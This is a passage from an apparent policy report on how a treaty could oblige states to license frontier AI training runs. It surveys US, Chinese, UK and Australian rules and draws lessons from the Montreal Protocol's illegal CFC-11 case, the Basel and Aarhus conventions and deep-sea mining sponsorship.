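The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closer to what a treaty duty to license would require. Under the act, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would license laboratories and authorise advanced development, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for the worst violations, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed that AI companies obtain a federal charter, as banks do, and renew it every ten years.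 Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes this as a framework, not an introduced bill. A charter would license the company, which might then carry out dozens of training runs before its next renewal, so a charter alone would not satisfy a treaty that required permission for each run.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump will still be president. The law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

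### China and the United Kingdom

China regulates generative AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, providers of services that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, officials can keep a chatbot off the market until they are satisfied, so the system works much like a release permit. Newer rules on human-like AI, in force since July 2026, also apply to services, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026).

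The 2023 measures exclude companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. If Company X were Chinese and kept its model for internal use, the measures would not require it to seek approval for the training run. To cover such runs, China would have to regulate the training of models as well as the release of services. Its regulator already examines AI companies before they launch a product, which should make this easier.

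The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has no frontier AI statute. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on the subject. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The UK AI Security Institute has the technical staff to test advanced models, but it relies on developers' cooperation and cannot forbid a training run. The UK would need to give the institute, or a regulator, legal powers before it could meet a duty to license.

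### Australia's planned rules

Australia, by contrast, has so far been an affected state more than a host state. Schwab and colleagues describe how hard it is for countries without a frontier developer to govern models made by companies they "cannot license or tax". Australia has responded by setting conditions for companies that want to do business there.

On 10 November 2026 the government announced six duties for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with changes in the rules. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government has not yet defined "frontier AI company", "serious risk", "reportable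 incident" or "rapidly". Given OpenAI's late notice of the Medicare intrusion, a fixed reporting deadline would be the most useful addition.

The government also accepted a recommendation to consider changes to the criminal law. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published in Information Age, describes one option, a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model "engages in harmful conduct" if the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove what an AI agent or its developer intended. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. The offence would in effect hold the company to the standard of care that international law applies to states. But prosecutors would still have to show which precautions were reasonable, and gathering evidence from a laboratory in California could be slow without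 American help.

According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a parliamentary committee's final report recommends placing evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI laboratories, which could give Australia some of that evidence earlier. Laboratories that train models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. The committee also wants to limit the use of information from companies' mandatory reports to penalise them. This could encourage honest reporting, and regulators could still impose penalties based on their own investigations.

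None of the six duties requires a company to get a permit to train a model. The committee recommends licences for AI infrastructure such as large data centres, but the proposed standards cover power, water and location, not what the computers are doing. In an earlier letter, the committee suggested something closer to a condition on a training permit. According to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, it suggested that companies training frontier models in Australia should have to give the Australian Signals Directorate early access to them.

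The distinction could soon matter, because OpenAI is involved in building a huge data centre outside Sydney (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). If OpenAI trained frontier models there, Australia would become a host state and would owe other countries the supervision it now wants from the United States. The proposed data-centre licence would be a convenient place to add a ban on unlicensed training runs.

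No jurisdiction in the table below would satisfy a treaty duty to license training runs above 10^27 operations:

| Jurisdiction | Type of law | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No comprehensive frontier law; voluntary testing and accord | A statute that bans unlicensed runs |
| California | Disclosure | Official approval before training, and larger penalties |
| New York | Registration and disclosure | A power to refuse permission |
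| Illinois | Disclosure and outside audit | An official decision based on the audit |
| China | Approval-like filing for public services | The same control over training |
| United Kingdom | No frontier law | A statute and a regulator with legal powers |
| Australia (planned) | Disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | An enacted law and permits for training |

The EU's AI Act, the strictest of the laws in force elsewhere, also lets companies train large models without a permit.

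If the treaty required only reasonable supervision, Illinois's audits would count in the United States' favour and China's assessments in China's, although the Illinois audits would cover only developers subject to that state's law.

### Why domestic law is no excuse

If the United States accepted a treaty duty to license and Congress never passed the law, the United States could not invoke its domestic law to justify the failure. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out this rule. The United States has not ratified that convention, but the rule is also customary law, and the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility contain a similar one.

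A death-penalty case shows how this works for a federation. In 2004 the ICJ ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of 51 Mexican citizens, because American officials had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In 2008 the US Supreme Court decided that neither the ICJ's judgment nor the president's instruction bound Texas without a statute from Congress. Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, that August. The ICJ then found that the United States had breached an order to prevent his execution, even though Texas had acted lawfully under American law.

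The same reasoning would apply if Texas allowed Company X to carry out an unlicensed run, because international law treats a US state's authorities, like State A's provincial government, as organs of the whole country. This rule can also help the federal government. If every state with a large data centre passed a good licensing law, the United States could rely on those laws even without a federal one.

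The United States would also struggle to argue that the Constitution stopped it from acting. In 1920 the Supreme Court upheld a federal law protecting migratory birds under a treaty with Britain, rejecting Missouri's claim that regulating the birds was a matter for the states. Congress can also regulate interstate commerce, a power that would cover nearly any frontier developer.

Canada, where Cohere is based, has a harder constitutional problem. In 1937 the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, ruled that the federal parliament could not implement labour treaties in areas of provincial jurisdiction. If AI licensing fell partly within provincial powers, Ottawa might need the provinces to pass laws too. Some treaties, such as the 1951 Refugee Convention, allow for this with a federal clause, which reduces the national government's duty in matters outside its control.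 In an AI treaty, such a clause could leave a data centre unregulated if its province had not passed the necessary law, so other states would have good reason to refuse the clause.

The US federal government has also discouraged some of the state laws it might later want to rely on. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. In February 2026, the White House told a Utah senator that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If the federal government blocks state rules without passing its own, it can hardly blame the states for the resulting gap in regulation, though it may have legitimate reasons to prefer one national rule to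 fifty.

The FRONTIER Act originally posed a similar risk because it would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan released a revised outline on 19 November that would let more protective state laws survive. If a treaty required licensing, a state could then add a permit requirement that Congress had left out.

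Even a government that intends to pass the necessary law can pass it late. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing statute until October 1998. The government could not submit its full declarations about private chemical plants until 2000, because companies at first had no legal duty to supply the information. Frontier AI can change a great deal in three years. An AI treaty could avoid this delay by requiring each host state to have its licensing law in force before it joins.

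## How environmental committees have handled breaches by private firms

Companies do not always obey licensing laws. China requires companies to hold a quota licence from its environment ministry to make, import or export any ozone-depleting chemical. Yet after 2012, hidden workshops there made CFC-11, a foam-making chemical that the Montreal Protocol had banned worldwide from 2010. This illegal production is probably the closest environmental precedent for Company X's unlicensed run.

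### How scientists found the illegal CFC-11

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reports measurements of the gas in air samples from remote sites. Its concentration fell at a steady rate between 2002 and 2012, then only about half as fast. Scientists had expected the decline to speed up, because governments had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006 and the remaining leaks from old insulating foam should shrink as the foam empties. Using their simplest model, Montzka and colleagues estimated that global emissions had risen from 54,000 tonnes a year to 67,000, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000.

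A change in air circulation could have slowed the decline, because CFC-11 breaks down high in the atmosphere and such a change can leave more of it near the ground. Montzka and colleagues therefore looked for other signs of new emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres, which widens when the north emits more, had grown by half. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, high autumn readings of CFC-11 had begun to coincide with high readings of other industrial chemicals from eastern Asia. Computer simulations suggested that air circulation might explain up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. Old foam was an unlikely explanation for the rest, because its leakage rate would have had to double in fifteen years, so the remaining explanation was unreported production.

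In 2019 a team led by Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol traced much of the global increase in CFC emissions to eastern China. The team used weather models to work out the origin of polluted air measured at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which often receive air from eastern China. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This rise made up at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The measurements could not show which industry was responsible, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. Too few stations covered Africa, South America and the rest of Asia to locate the remainder.

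Undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had already obtained evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces used CFC-11 to make insulating foam, and laboratory tests of foam samples confirmed the chemical's presence, Climate Control News reported. EIA's *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions* reports that more than 85 per cent of the companies surveyed admitted using CFC-11. The group estimated that China had emitted between 10,300 and 12,200 tonnes of the chemical a year from 2012 to 2017.

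EIA also suggested that rising prices for substitutes led some manufacturers to secretly go back to CFC-11, which was banned, as *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes. Prices rose after China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012 and began to phase out HCFC-141b, a legal substitute for CFC-11, in 2013. If EIA is right, the government's own rules had made cheating more profitable, which a careful regulator might have foreseen.

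### China's inspections and penalties

When EIA handed out its report at a treaty meeting in July 2018, the Chinese delegation accused it of using unreliable sources and making "baseless accusations against a fellow party". By November the delegation was describing China's system for monitoring ozone-depleting substances as "extremely weak", Yang reports.

Between August and October 2018, Chinese inspectors visited 1,172 companies and tested products from 394 of them. China reported in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) that the authorities fined six companies a total of 1.4 million yuan, an average of about 233,000 yuan (roughly $34,000) each. Ten chemical producers had also set up rewards for tips about illegal activity, worth up to 500,000 yuan, or about twice the average fine.

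In the summer of 2019, inspectors tested products from another 322 companies and sent samples from 37 of them to laboratories. Even if all those samples had contained CFC-11, that would be about 11 per cent of the companies tested, far below EIA's 85 per cent. EIA was looking for users of the chemical, so its sample was probably not typical of the industry.

The authorities also closed three hidden workshops that made CFC-11:

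| Workshop | Closed | Raw material found (tonnes) | CFC-11 found (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dandong, Liaoning, behind a seafood processor | July 2018 | 145 | None listed |
| Mengzhou, Henan, in an idle machine works | July 2018 | 32.6 | 29.9 |
| Bo'ai, Henan, in an idle resin workshop | May 2019 | 70 | 13 |
| Total | | 247.6 | 42.9 |

If global emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, the 43 tonnes of CFC-11 equalled little more than one day of the increase. The raw material, carbon tetrachloride, could have made about 220 tonnes more, bringing the total to about a week of the increase. EIA also complained that China's enforcement data did not explain the scale of the emissions. The workshops may have sold far more than they had in stock, and inspectors found no production records in Dandong. Other workshops may also have gone undetected.

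The case exposed weaknesses in the law and its enforcement. China supervised about fifty licensed producers closely, but the foam industry consisted of many small firms. According to Yang, regulators had not expected CFC-11 to return and lacked the procedures, equipment and penalties to deal with it. In September 2019 the ministry had to clarify that the offence of producing without a permit covered chemicals that China had phased out. The government substantially increased the penalties in 2024.

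The ministry also began to monitor the raw material. From June 2019 it sent teams of inspectors in two-week shifts to all sixteen plants that produced carbon tetrachloride as a by-product, and from 2020 it required automatic monitoring of their output. This was more practical than searching every foam factory in the country. An AI regulator could similarly track large purchases of chips.

### What the treaty's members decided

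Other governments put pressure on China. At the July 2018 meeting, Samoa warned that small island states' efforts would be wasted if the big producers did not comply. Japan said it might be difficult to keep supporting the fund that helps developing countries meet their obligations, of which China was the largest beneficiary.

The formal decisions were milder, and neither names China. In UNEP's *Decision XXX/3*, from November 2018, the parties expressed "serious concern" about the emissions and commissioned expert reports. They asked every party to enforce the ban and to tell the Secretariat of any "potential deviations from compliance". A year later, in UNEP's *Decision XXXI/3*, they asked any party that discovered it had exceeded its CFC-11 limit to explain the circumstances. They also encouraged all parties to look for illegal production and to report how they had dealt with significant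 cases.

The Implementation Committee attached a general paper on illegal production and trade to the report of its sixty-third meeting. But no party appears to have filed a formal complaint, and Yang concludes that China avoided "formal attribution and penalty". CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, however, called the episode the "first known substantive violation" of the Protocol.

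The committee made no finding against China, although the Protocol imposes an obligation of result. China's production limit was zero, apart from exempt uses, so in principle any illegal production would exceed it. But the committee normally compares the figures a party reports with its limit, and China had no figures for workshops it did not know about. Air samples could not easily supply those figures, because they measure emissions rather than production, and foam can hold CFC-11 for decades. The Protocol's definition of production also subtracts whatever a country destroys by an approved method, so China could argue that the 43 tonnes it seized and destroyed did not count.

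The parties have made a similar allowance for smuggling. UNEP's *Compilation of information provided by parties on illegal trade practices* explains that illegally traded chemicals do not count towards a party's consumption if they stay off its domestic market. This gives governments a reason to seize and report smuggled goods.

Emissions fell quickly even without a formal finding. Between 2018 and 2019, global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, to 52,000 tonnes a year. Eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, compared with an average of about 7,200 before the rise. Montzka told CIRES that the Protocol appeared to have passed a major test.

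The treaty process may not explain all of the decline in CFC-11 emissions. In eastern China, emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, which can escape when a factory makes CFC-11, declined one to two years before emissions of CFC-11 did. This suggests that production was already falling in 2017 and 2018, whereas the first known raids took place in July 2018. The damage also continues, because foam and other products in eastern China may contain up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before the illegal production began.

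The Protocol's reporting system still has gaps. The CFC-11 case led the Secretariat to write a paper on possible weaknesses in the non-compliance procedure (EIA 2025). Scientists have also detected more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than governments report. The Protocol's scientific panel estimates that unreported emissions from China account for 18 to 55 per cent of the global discrepancy between 2015 and 2022 (cited in IGSD 2024). In 2024 the parties approved $400,000 to assess possible sites for new monitoring stations.

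### Returning illegal waste under the Basel Convention

The Basel Convention of 1989 deals with private wrongdoing more directly. It controls international shipments of hazardous and household waste, which private companies usually arrange. Under Article 9, a shipment is illegal if, for example, the exporter did not notify the countries concerned or obtained their consent by fraud. The next step depends on who was at fault:

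- **The exporter or the producer of the waste:** the exporting state must ensure that the company takes the waste back, or take it back itself if necessary. If return is impracticable, it must arrange proper disposal elsewhere.
- **The importer or the disposal company:** the importing state must ensure that the company disposes of the waste safely, or do so itself if necessary.
- **Nobody can establish who was at fault:** the states concerned must cooperate to dispose of it safely.

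In the first two cases the state has 30 days from learning of the shipment, unless the states concerned agree otherwise.

The company's conduct determines which state must act, even if that state was careful. A country with a good customs service must still take the waste back if an exporter deceived its officials. Article 9 separately requires each party to pass laws that prevent and punish illegal shipments. A committee applying the article would therefore use the company's conduct to identify the responsible state, then examine that state's clean-up and legislation.

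A state can take years to remedy a private firm's breach, as Canada did. In 2013 and 2014 a private Canadian company shipped to the Philippines 103 containers labelled as recyclable plastic, many of which held household rubbish. Canada at first said its own law gave it no power to make the company take them back. It brought 69 of the containers back in 2019, after the Philippines had withdrawn its ambassador.

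An AI treaty could adapt Article 9 for variant 1, in which Company X deceived the regulator. State A would have to make Company X lock away or delete the model within a fixed time, or do it itself if the company refused. Nobody would need to decide first whether State A had supervised the company properly. The comparison is imperfect because waste stays in its containers, whereas Company X could copy the model before State A reached it.

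### The Lithuanian landfill case

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives people the right to take part in decisions about projects that affect their environment. Members of the public can complain to its Compliance Committee, which they cannot do under the Montreal or Basel procedures. One complaint came from a community group in Kazokiškės, a Lithuanian village where the authorities had approved a large landfill.

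In 2008 the committee found that Lithuania had not complied with the convention. The public notice had described a discussion of waste management in the Vilnius region, without making clear that it concerned a major landfill in the residents' neighbourhood. Lithuanian law also gave people only ten working days to study the environmental report and prepare comments, a period the committee considered too short.

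Lithuania had left much of the public consultation to the project's developer. The committee held that a state could not rely solely on a developer to consult the public, because people must be able to get information from a public authority and send their comments to one. It examined Lithuania's law and how officials had applied it. The developer's honesty was irrelevant, because even an honest developer has an interest in getting its project approved.

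A similar problem could arise if an AI treaty required independent safety tests and State A let Company X choose the testers, decide what they could examine and summarise their results for the regulator. A committee following the Lithuanian case could criticise this arrangement without showing that Company X had concealed anything.

### Why non-compliance is not the same as state responsibility

None of these committees decides whether a state has committed an internationally wrongful act. If a court finds that a state has done so, the state must end the wrong and make full reparation, and an injured state may be entitled to take countermeasures. A committee's finding of non-compliance normally leads only to the measures that the treaty's members have agreed on.

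The same facts can support both conclusions. If State A exceeds a binding limit without a legal excuse such as force majeure, it has normally also committed an internationally wrongful act. But State B would have to prove this to a court, which would make its own decision.

A court would probably also demand stronger evidence. The Montreal procedure sets no standard of proof, and the committee rarely needs one when a party's own figures show that it has exceeded its limit. In the Bosnian genocide case, the ICJ required "fully conclusive" evidence for the claim that Serbia had committed genocide, and a high level of certainty for the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent it. The air samples were good evidence that somebody in eastern China was releasing CFC-11, but a state that sued China for poor supervision would also have had to show what officials knew and what they could have done.

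Treaties usually keep compliance procedures separate from dispute settlement. The Montreal Protocol's compliance procedure applies "without prejudice" to dispute settlement under the Protocol's parent treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. The Basel and Aarhus procedures contain similar clauses. A state can therefore pursue a legal claim whether or not the committee has made a finding. In a 2024 chapter on pandemic law, Caroline Foster expects committees and courts to complement each other, with states turning to courts only occasionally.

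It is also difficult to take a state to court under the ozone treaties. One state can force another into arbitration or before the ICJ only if both have accepted the same procedure in advance. Otherwise, it can request a conciliation commission, whose recommendations both states must consider in good faith but need not follow.

A court could use a committee's finding as evidence, but the finding's weight would depend partly on how the committee had established the facts. In the Bosnian case, the ICJ gave considerable weight to a United Nations report on Srebrenica because the people who prepared it were independent, had taken care and had used many sources. A finding based only on State A's letters would deserve less weight.

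Judges also consider committees' interpretations of the law. Lord Carnwath, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, said in 2012 that the Aarhus committee's decisions on standards of public participation "deserve respect". But in a 2021 case between Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, the ICJ declined to follow the UN racial discrimination committee's interpretation of its own treaty.

Two features of the Montreal procedure would limit what a court could learn from it. The committee's public report must leave out confidential information, which in an AI case might include Company X's computing logs. Governments may also be less candid if they expect a court to read what they tell the committee. China's description of its monitoring as "extremely weak" would have helped any state trying to prove a lack of due diligence. An AI treaty could bar such admissions from court while allowing judges to see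 evidence that inspectors had gathered independently.

### What the committees would say about Company X

In variant 1, even if State A had guaranteed a result, a committee like the Montreal Protocol's might not be able to establish that State A had failed to achieve it. If Company X's forged logs showed a training run just below the threshold, the committee might never obtain the true figure. It could not visit the data centre without an invitation, and a training run leaves nothing in the atmosphere that foreign scientists could measure.

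The CFC-11 case suggests that the treaty's members would express concern and ask every state to check its own companies. If State A discovered the deception, prosecuted Company X and installed better meters, it could well avoid a formal finding. That might be fair to State A, but State B would have no official record that the run had broken the limit. An AI committee would do better to record the shortfall and state separately whether State A was at fault.

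A committee that followed the Lithuanian case would ask how much of the supervision State A had left to Company X. It could find that State A itself had fallen short if the regulator had simply accepted the company's declaration, but State A would have a good defence if the regulator had made its own checks.

In variant 2, State A had no licensing law. If the treaty required one, both the Lithuanian approach and the legislative duty in Article 9 would support a finding. State A would also struggle to secure the model, since it might have no legal power to seize it. Canada similarly said it had no power to order the return of the waste.

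A committee like Montreal's would probably offer State A advice and agree on a timetable for passing the law. This is sensible when a government lacks staff or expertise, but allowing a year would be risky here because Company X's data centre could complete ten more runs of the same size in that time. The committee should therefore ask State A to issue an emergency order halting all runs above the threshold until its parliament has passed the law.

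## What changes when there are few companies and they can move

The lessons of the environmental committees may not apply to AI if the industry is too different. The common argument that environmental treaties govern countless scattered polluters, whereas AI rules would bind a few companies, is right about climate change but wrong about the Montreal Protocol. Greenhouse gases come from cars, boilers, cattle, cement works and power stations in every country, and no government could list everyone who emits them. But a small group of companies made most of the world's CFCs, which the Montreal Protocol controls.

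### How few companies made CFCs

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, five companies made CFCs in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988) give each company's share of the rights to supply the American market. DuPont had 46 per cent, Allied-Signal had 24 per cent, and Pennwalt, Kaiser and Racon together had 26 per cent. Eight importers shared the remainder, which was less than 4 per cent. The staff calculated that the market was as concentrated as one with 3.4 firms of equal size.

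DuPont also had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity in the mid-1970s (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997). A decade later, a campaign newsletter put its share of world production at 20 to 25 per cent (Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone*, 1986). The European Community and the United States made 77 per cent of the recorded output of the two main CFCs in 1987, according to figures in a report for the US energy department (McDonald, *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, 1989). Thirteen producers from around the world set up joint programmes to test substitutes in 1987 and 1988 (Falkner, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, 2005). Including Soviet and Chinese factories would add a few more producers.

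CFCs had far more users than producers. The users ranged from electronics manufacturers to small refrigerator repair shops, and McDonald explains that negotiators limited national production and consumption because users were so hard to monitor. How concentrated an industry looks therefore depends partly on where in the supply chain a treaty sets its limit. For example, far fewer companies mine coal than burn it, and far fewer train AI models than use them.

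There is no agreed list of frontier developers. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, refers to a "handful of labs" based mainly in the United States. Five companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 train leading models: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Adding Microsoft, four Chinese developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu), Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada brings the total to twelve companies in four countries. Schwab and colleagues use a stricter standard and count no frontier developers in the EU, which would exclude Mistral.

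On either count, AI today is about as concentrated as the CFC industry was in 1987. The number of companies covered also depends on the treaty's threshold. Company X needs about a million chips for its run of 3 × 10^27 operations, but a thousand of the same chips could reach 10^24 operations in less than twelve days. A treaty with a threshold of 10^24 operations would cover many more companies.

### Why other companies cannot offset a forbidden run

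Suppose a country has 1,000 equal emitters, each with a limit of one tonne. If 20 of them exceed their limits by 10 per cent and the rest emit exactly their limit, the country emits 1,002 tonnes, which is 0.2 per cent too much. The other 980 could cancel the excess by each emitting about 0.2 per cent less.

Suppose State A has four AI developers and has guaranteed that none of them will carry out an unlicensed run above 10^27 operations. If Company X carries one out, State A has broken its guarantee, even if the other three comply.

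The CFC figures suggest that one company can put State A in breach because the AI treaty in the example forbids a particular act, not because there are few companies. The Protocol instead limits a national total. If DuPont had supplied 10 per cent more than its allocation, the American total would have been 4.6 per cent too high, but the other suppliers could have offset this by cutting their own sales by about 8.5 per cent. Similarly, if the AI treaty capped State A's training at 4 × 10^27 operations a year, Company X's run would leave 1 × 10^27 for its three competitors, and State A could stay within the cap. But a national total is a poor measure of danger in AI, so drafters will probably prefer to forbid individual runs.

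A committee gets less warning when there are few companies. If each of the 1,000 emitters has an independent 2 per cent chance of exceeding its limit in a given year, about 20 will do so, and the national excess will usually be between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent. If each of four developers has an independent 2 per cent chance of carrying out a forbidden run, State A will comply fully in about 92 years out of 100 and fail completely in the other eight. Montreal's committee can see a country's figures rising and offer help. An AI committee that waited for a shortfall in the figures would have nothing to discuss until the model existed, so it would need to examine earlier signs of trouble, such as breached permit conditions or late reports.

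### A short list makes ignorance a weak excuse

*Apportionment of baseline production allowances for class I controlled substances*, in the online edition of US federal rules (eCFR), still listed DuPont and its competitors by name in August 2026. A regulator in State A could draw up a similar list of AI developers in an afternoon. It would need 40 inspectors to assign ten to each of four companies, but 10,000 to do the same for 1,000 emitters.

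Cost estimates from the CFC case support this. The EPA considered approving a technical plan for every factory that made or used CFCs, and estimated that this would cost companies $227 million at first and $122 million a year afterwards. Federal Trade Commission staff compared this with tradable permits, auctions or fees, which would cost $1 million to $23.6 million a year. Some of the difference comes from simpler paperwork, but a regulator that deals mainly with producers also has far fewer sites to visit.

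The small number of companies matters for due diligence, because a state must act on what it should have known. State A could hardly claim that it had never heard of Company X, or that it had not realised a company with a million chips might train a very large model. In variant 1, where Company X deceived the regulator, State A could still claim that it did not know the true size of the run, but a committee should be harder to convince when State A had only four companies to check.

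China's hidden CFC-11 workshops show that the official list can be incomplete. But a data centre with a million chips is much harder to overlook than a workshop behind a seafood processor. The excuse that a state overlooked a site would therefore be stronger under a treaty with a threshold low enough to cover small sites.

### When the government needs the company

A government with only a few developers may be reluctant to confront any of them. If State A's army and ministries rely on Company X's models, revoking the company's permit would disrupt the government's work. If Company X is the only large developer in the country, State A may also fear losing the industry to rival states.

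American CFC producers had some experience of this. The United States banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978, while European governments let their companies continue. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont and other American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of the ban. DuPont supported international limits in 1986, and Maxwell and Briscoe argue that commercial interests were an important reason. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and fewer competitors would be able to make them.

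Governments' positions also tended to follow their companies' plans. In the early 1990s most European governments wanted to phase out HCFCs, substitutes that still did some damage to the ozone layer. According to Falkner, the exception was France, whose main producer, Elf Atochem, was expanding its HCFC output. McDonald notes that the French state had owned 58 per cent of the parent company in 1989. A committee would have had good reason to be wary of France's assurances about Elf Atochem, although this does not prove that the company dictated French policy.

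Regulators may also depend on companies for expertise. Falkner found that governments never seriously considered setting up their own research programmes to replace CFCs, so they depended on the producers to tell them how quickly a phase-out was possible. An AI regulator could be in the same position if the only people who understood Company X's training methods worked for Company X. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) suggest that an international organisation could monitor companies on behalf of states that want the help. That would suit a small host state with few specialists. The United States and China would be harder to persuade, and Trager and colleagues warn that states might try to use monitoring to obtain a laboratory's technology.

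None of this makes Company X's conduct attributable to State A, since sharing a company's interests does not amount to instructing it. But it does affect how much a committee should rely on State A's word. If a government that stands to gain from a forbidden run says the company deceived it, the committee should require more evidence than a letter from the ministry that promotes the industry.

### Which state answers for a company that moves

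So far Company X has had its headquarters and its data centre in State A. Suppose instead that it stays registered in State A but rents a data centre in State C and sells the finished model to users in State D. A parent company in State E owns it. Each state has some power over the company:

| Link with Company X | State | What the state can do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A | Demand records and prosecute the company | It cannot inspect a data centre abroad without consent |
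| Data centre | C | Enter the building and stop the run | The company can rent elsewhere next time |
| Users | D | Restrict or block the service | The model already exists |
| Parent company | E | Order the parent to restrain its subsidiary | Ownership can be hard to trace |

In 1970, the ICJ had to choose between registration and ownership in a case about Barcelona Traction, which supplied electricity in Spain. The company was registered in Canada, but most of its shareholders were Belgian. When Belgium sued Spain over the company's bankruptcy, the Court held that only Canada could bring a claim for harm to the company itself. Although the case concerned which state may protect a company, rather than which must answer for it, it suggests that Company X would most naturally count as State A's if a treaty referred simply to a state's "companies". It also suggests that State E could argue that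 its investors' shareholdings do not make it responsible for Company X.

The Montreal Protocol avoids the question by counting production where it takes place. A 1981 industry list published by UNEP shows that DuPont reported production through subsidiaries in the Netherlands, Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. Under the Protocol, a Mexican factory's output counts towards Mexico's limit even if an American company owns the factory. When Elf Atochem's parent group bought Racon, the output of Racon's factories still counted towards the American limit. The Protocol also lets one party transfer production rights to another, so a company can move production across a border without raising the combined limit.

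CFC producers had less freedom to choose a country than AI developers do. Maxwell and Briscoe explain that transport was expensive compared with the price of the chemicals, so companies built factories near large markets. An AI developer can serve customers across the world from one data centre and can rent the machines instead of building them, as some Chinese developers have done overseas.

A company can also divide a single training run between countries. Company X could perform 6 × 10^26 operations in State A, copy the partly trained model to State C and perform another 6 × 10^26 there. If the model takes up ten terabytes, an ordinary ten-gigabit connection would transfer it in a little over two hours. The total is above the treaty's threshold, but neither state has hosted more than 60 per cent of the threshold amount. A treaty that counted operations only by territory would miss the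 breach. The treaty should count every operation used to train a model, wherever it took place, and require State C to ask how much training a model has already had before allowing more.

If the treaty contains an obligation of result, it also needs to specify which state is in breach. Otherwise State A and State C might each blame the other, or State B might count the same run against both. The state where the training crosses the threshold is a sensible choice, because it can physically stop the machines. Under a duty of care, more than one state can be in breach. State C may have failed to inspect the data centre, while State A may have failed to make its company report training abroad, and each would be responsible for its own omission.

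State D is more likely to complain about the model than to be held responsible for it. It can refuse to let Company X sell there, as Australia might under its planned rules, but State D still depends on decisions made elsewhere. The Lowy Institute cites the sudden shutoff of Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, as proof that a foreign government can withdraw access without offering users any recourse.

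### Contracts and sponsors in deep-sea mining

Deep-sea mining is probably the closest existing parallel, since it involves a few specialised companies that can choose which state sponsors them. They want to collect nodules, potato-sized lumps of metal ore, from seabed outside any country's territory. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea puts this seabed under the International Seabed Authority. According to Alberts and Alegría's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, the Authority has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001. Seventeen cover parts of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Nobody has yet begun mining on a commercial scale.

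A private company contracts directly with the Authority, so it owes duties to an international body that can suspend or end the contract for serious and persistent violations. The company also needs a sponsoring state that belongs to the convention and accepts a duty to supervise the company. If the state withdraws its sponsorship, the withdrawal takes effect six months after it notifies the Authority, or on a later date if it names one. The company must find another sponsor by then or risk losing the contract. The former sponsor remains responsible for obligations that arose while it was the sponsor. An AI treaty could use the same rule to stop a host state from escaping responsibility when a developer leaves.

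Under the convention, if nationals of one member state control a company registered in another, both states are supposed to sponsor it. In practice, the Authority has largely accepted sponsorship by the state of registration alone, so a company can choose which state supervises it by setting up a subsidiary there. The Seabed Disputes Chamber warned against this in 2011, when it referred to sponsoring states "of convenience", by analogy with ships that fly the flag of a lenient country.

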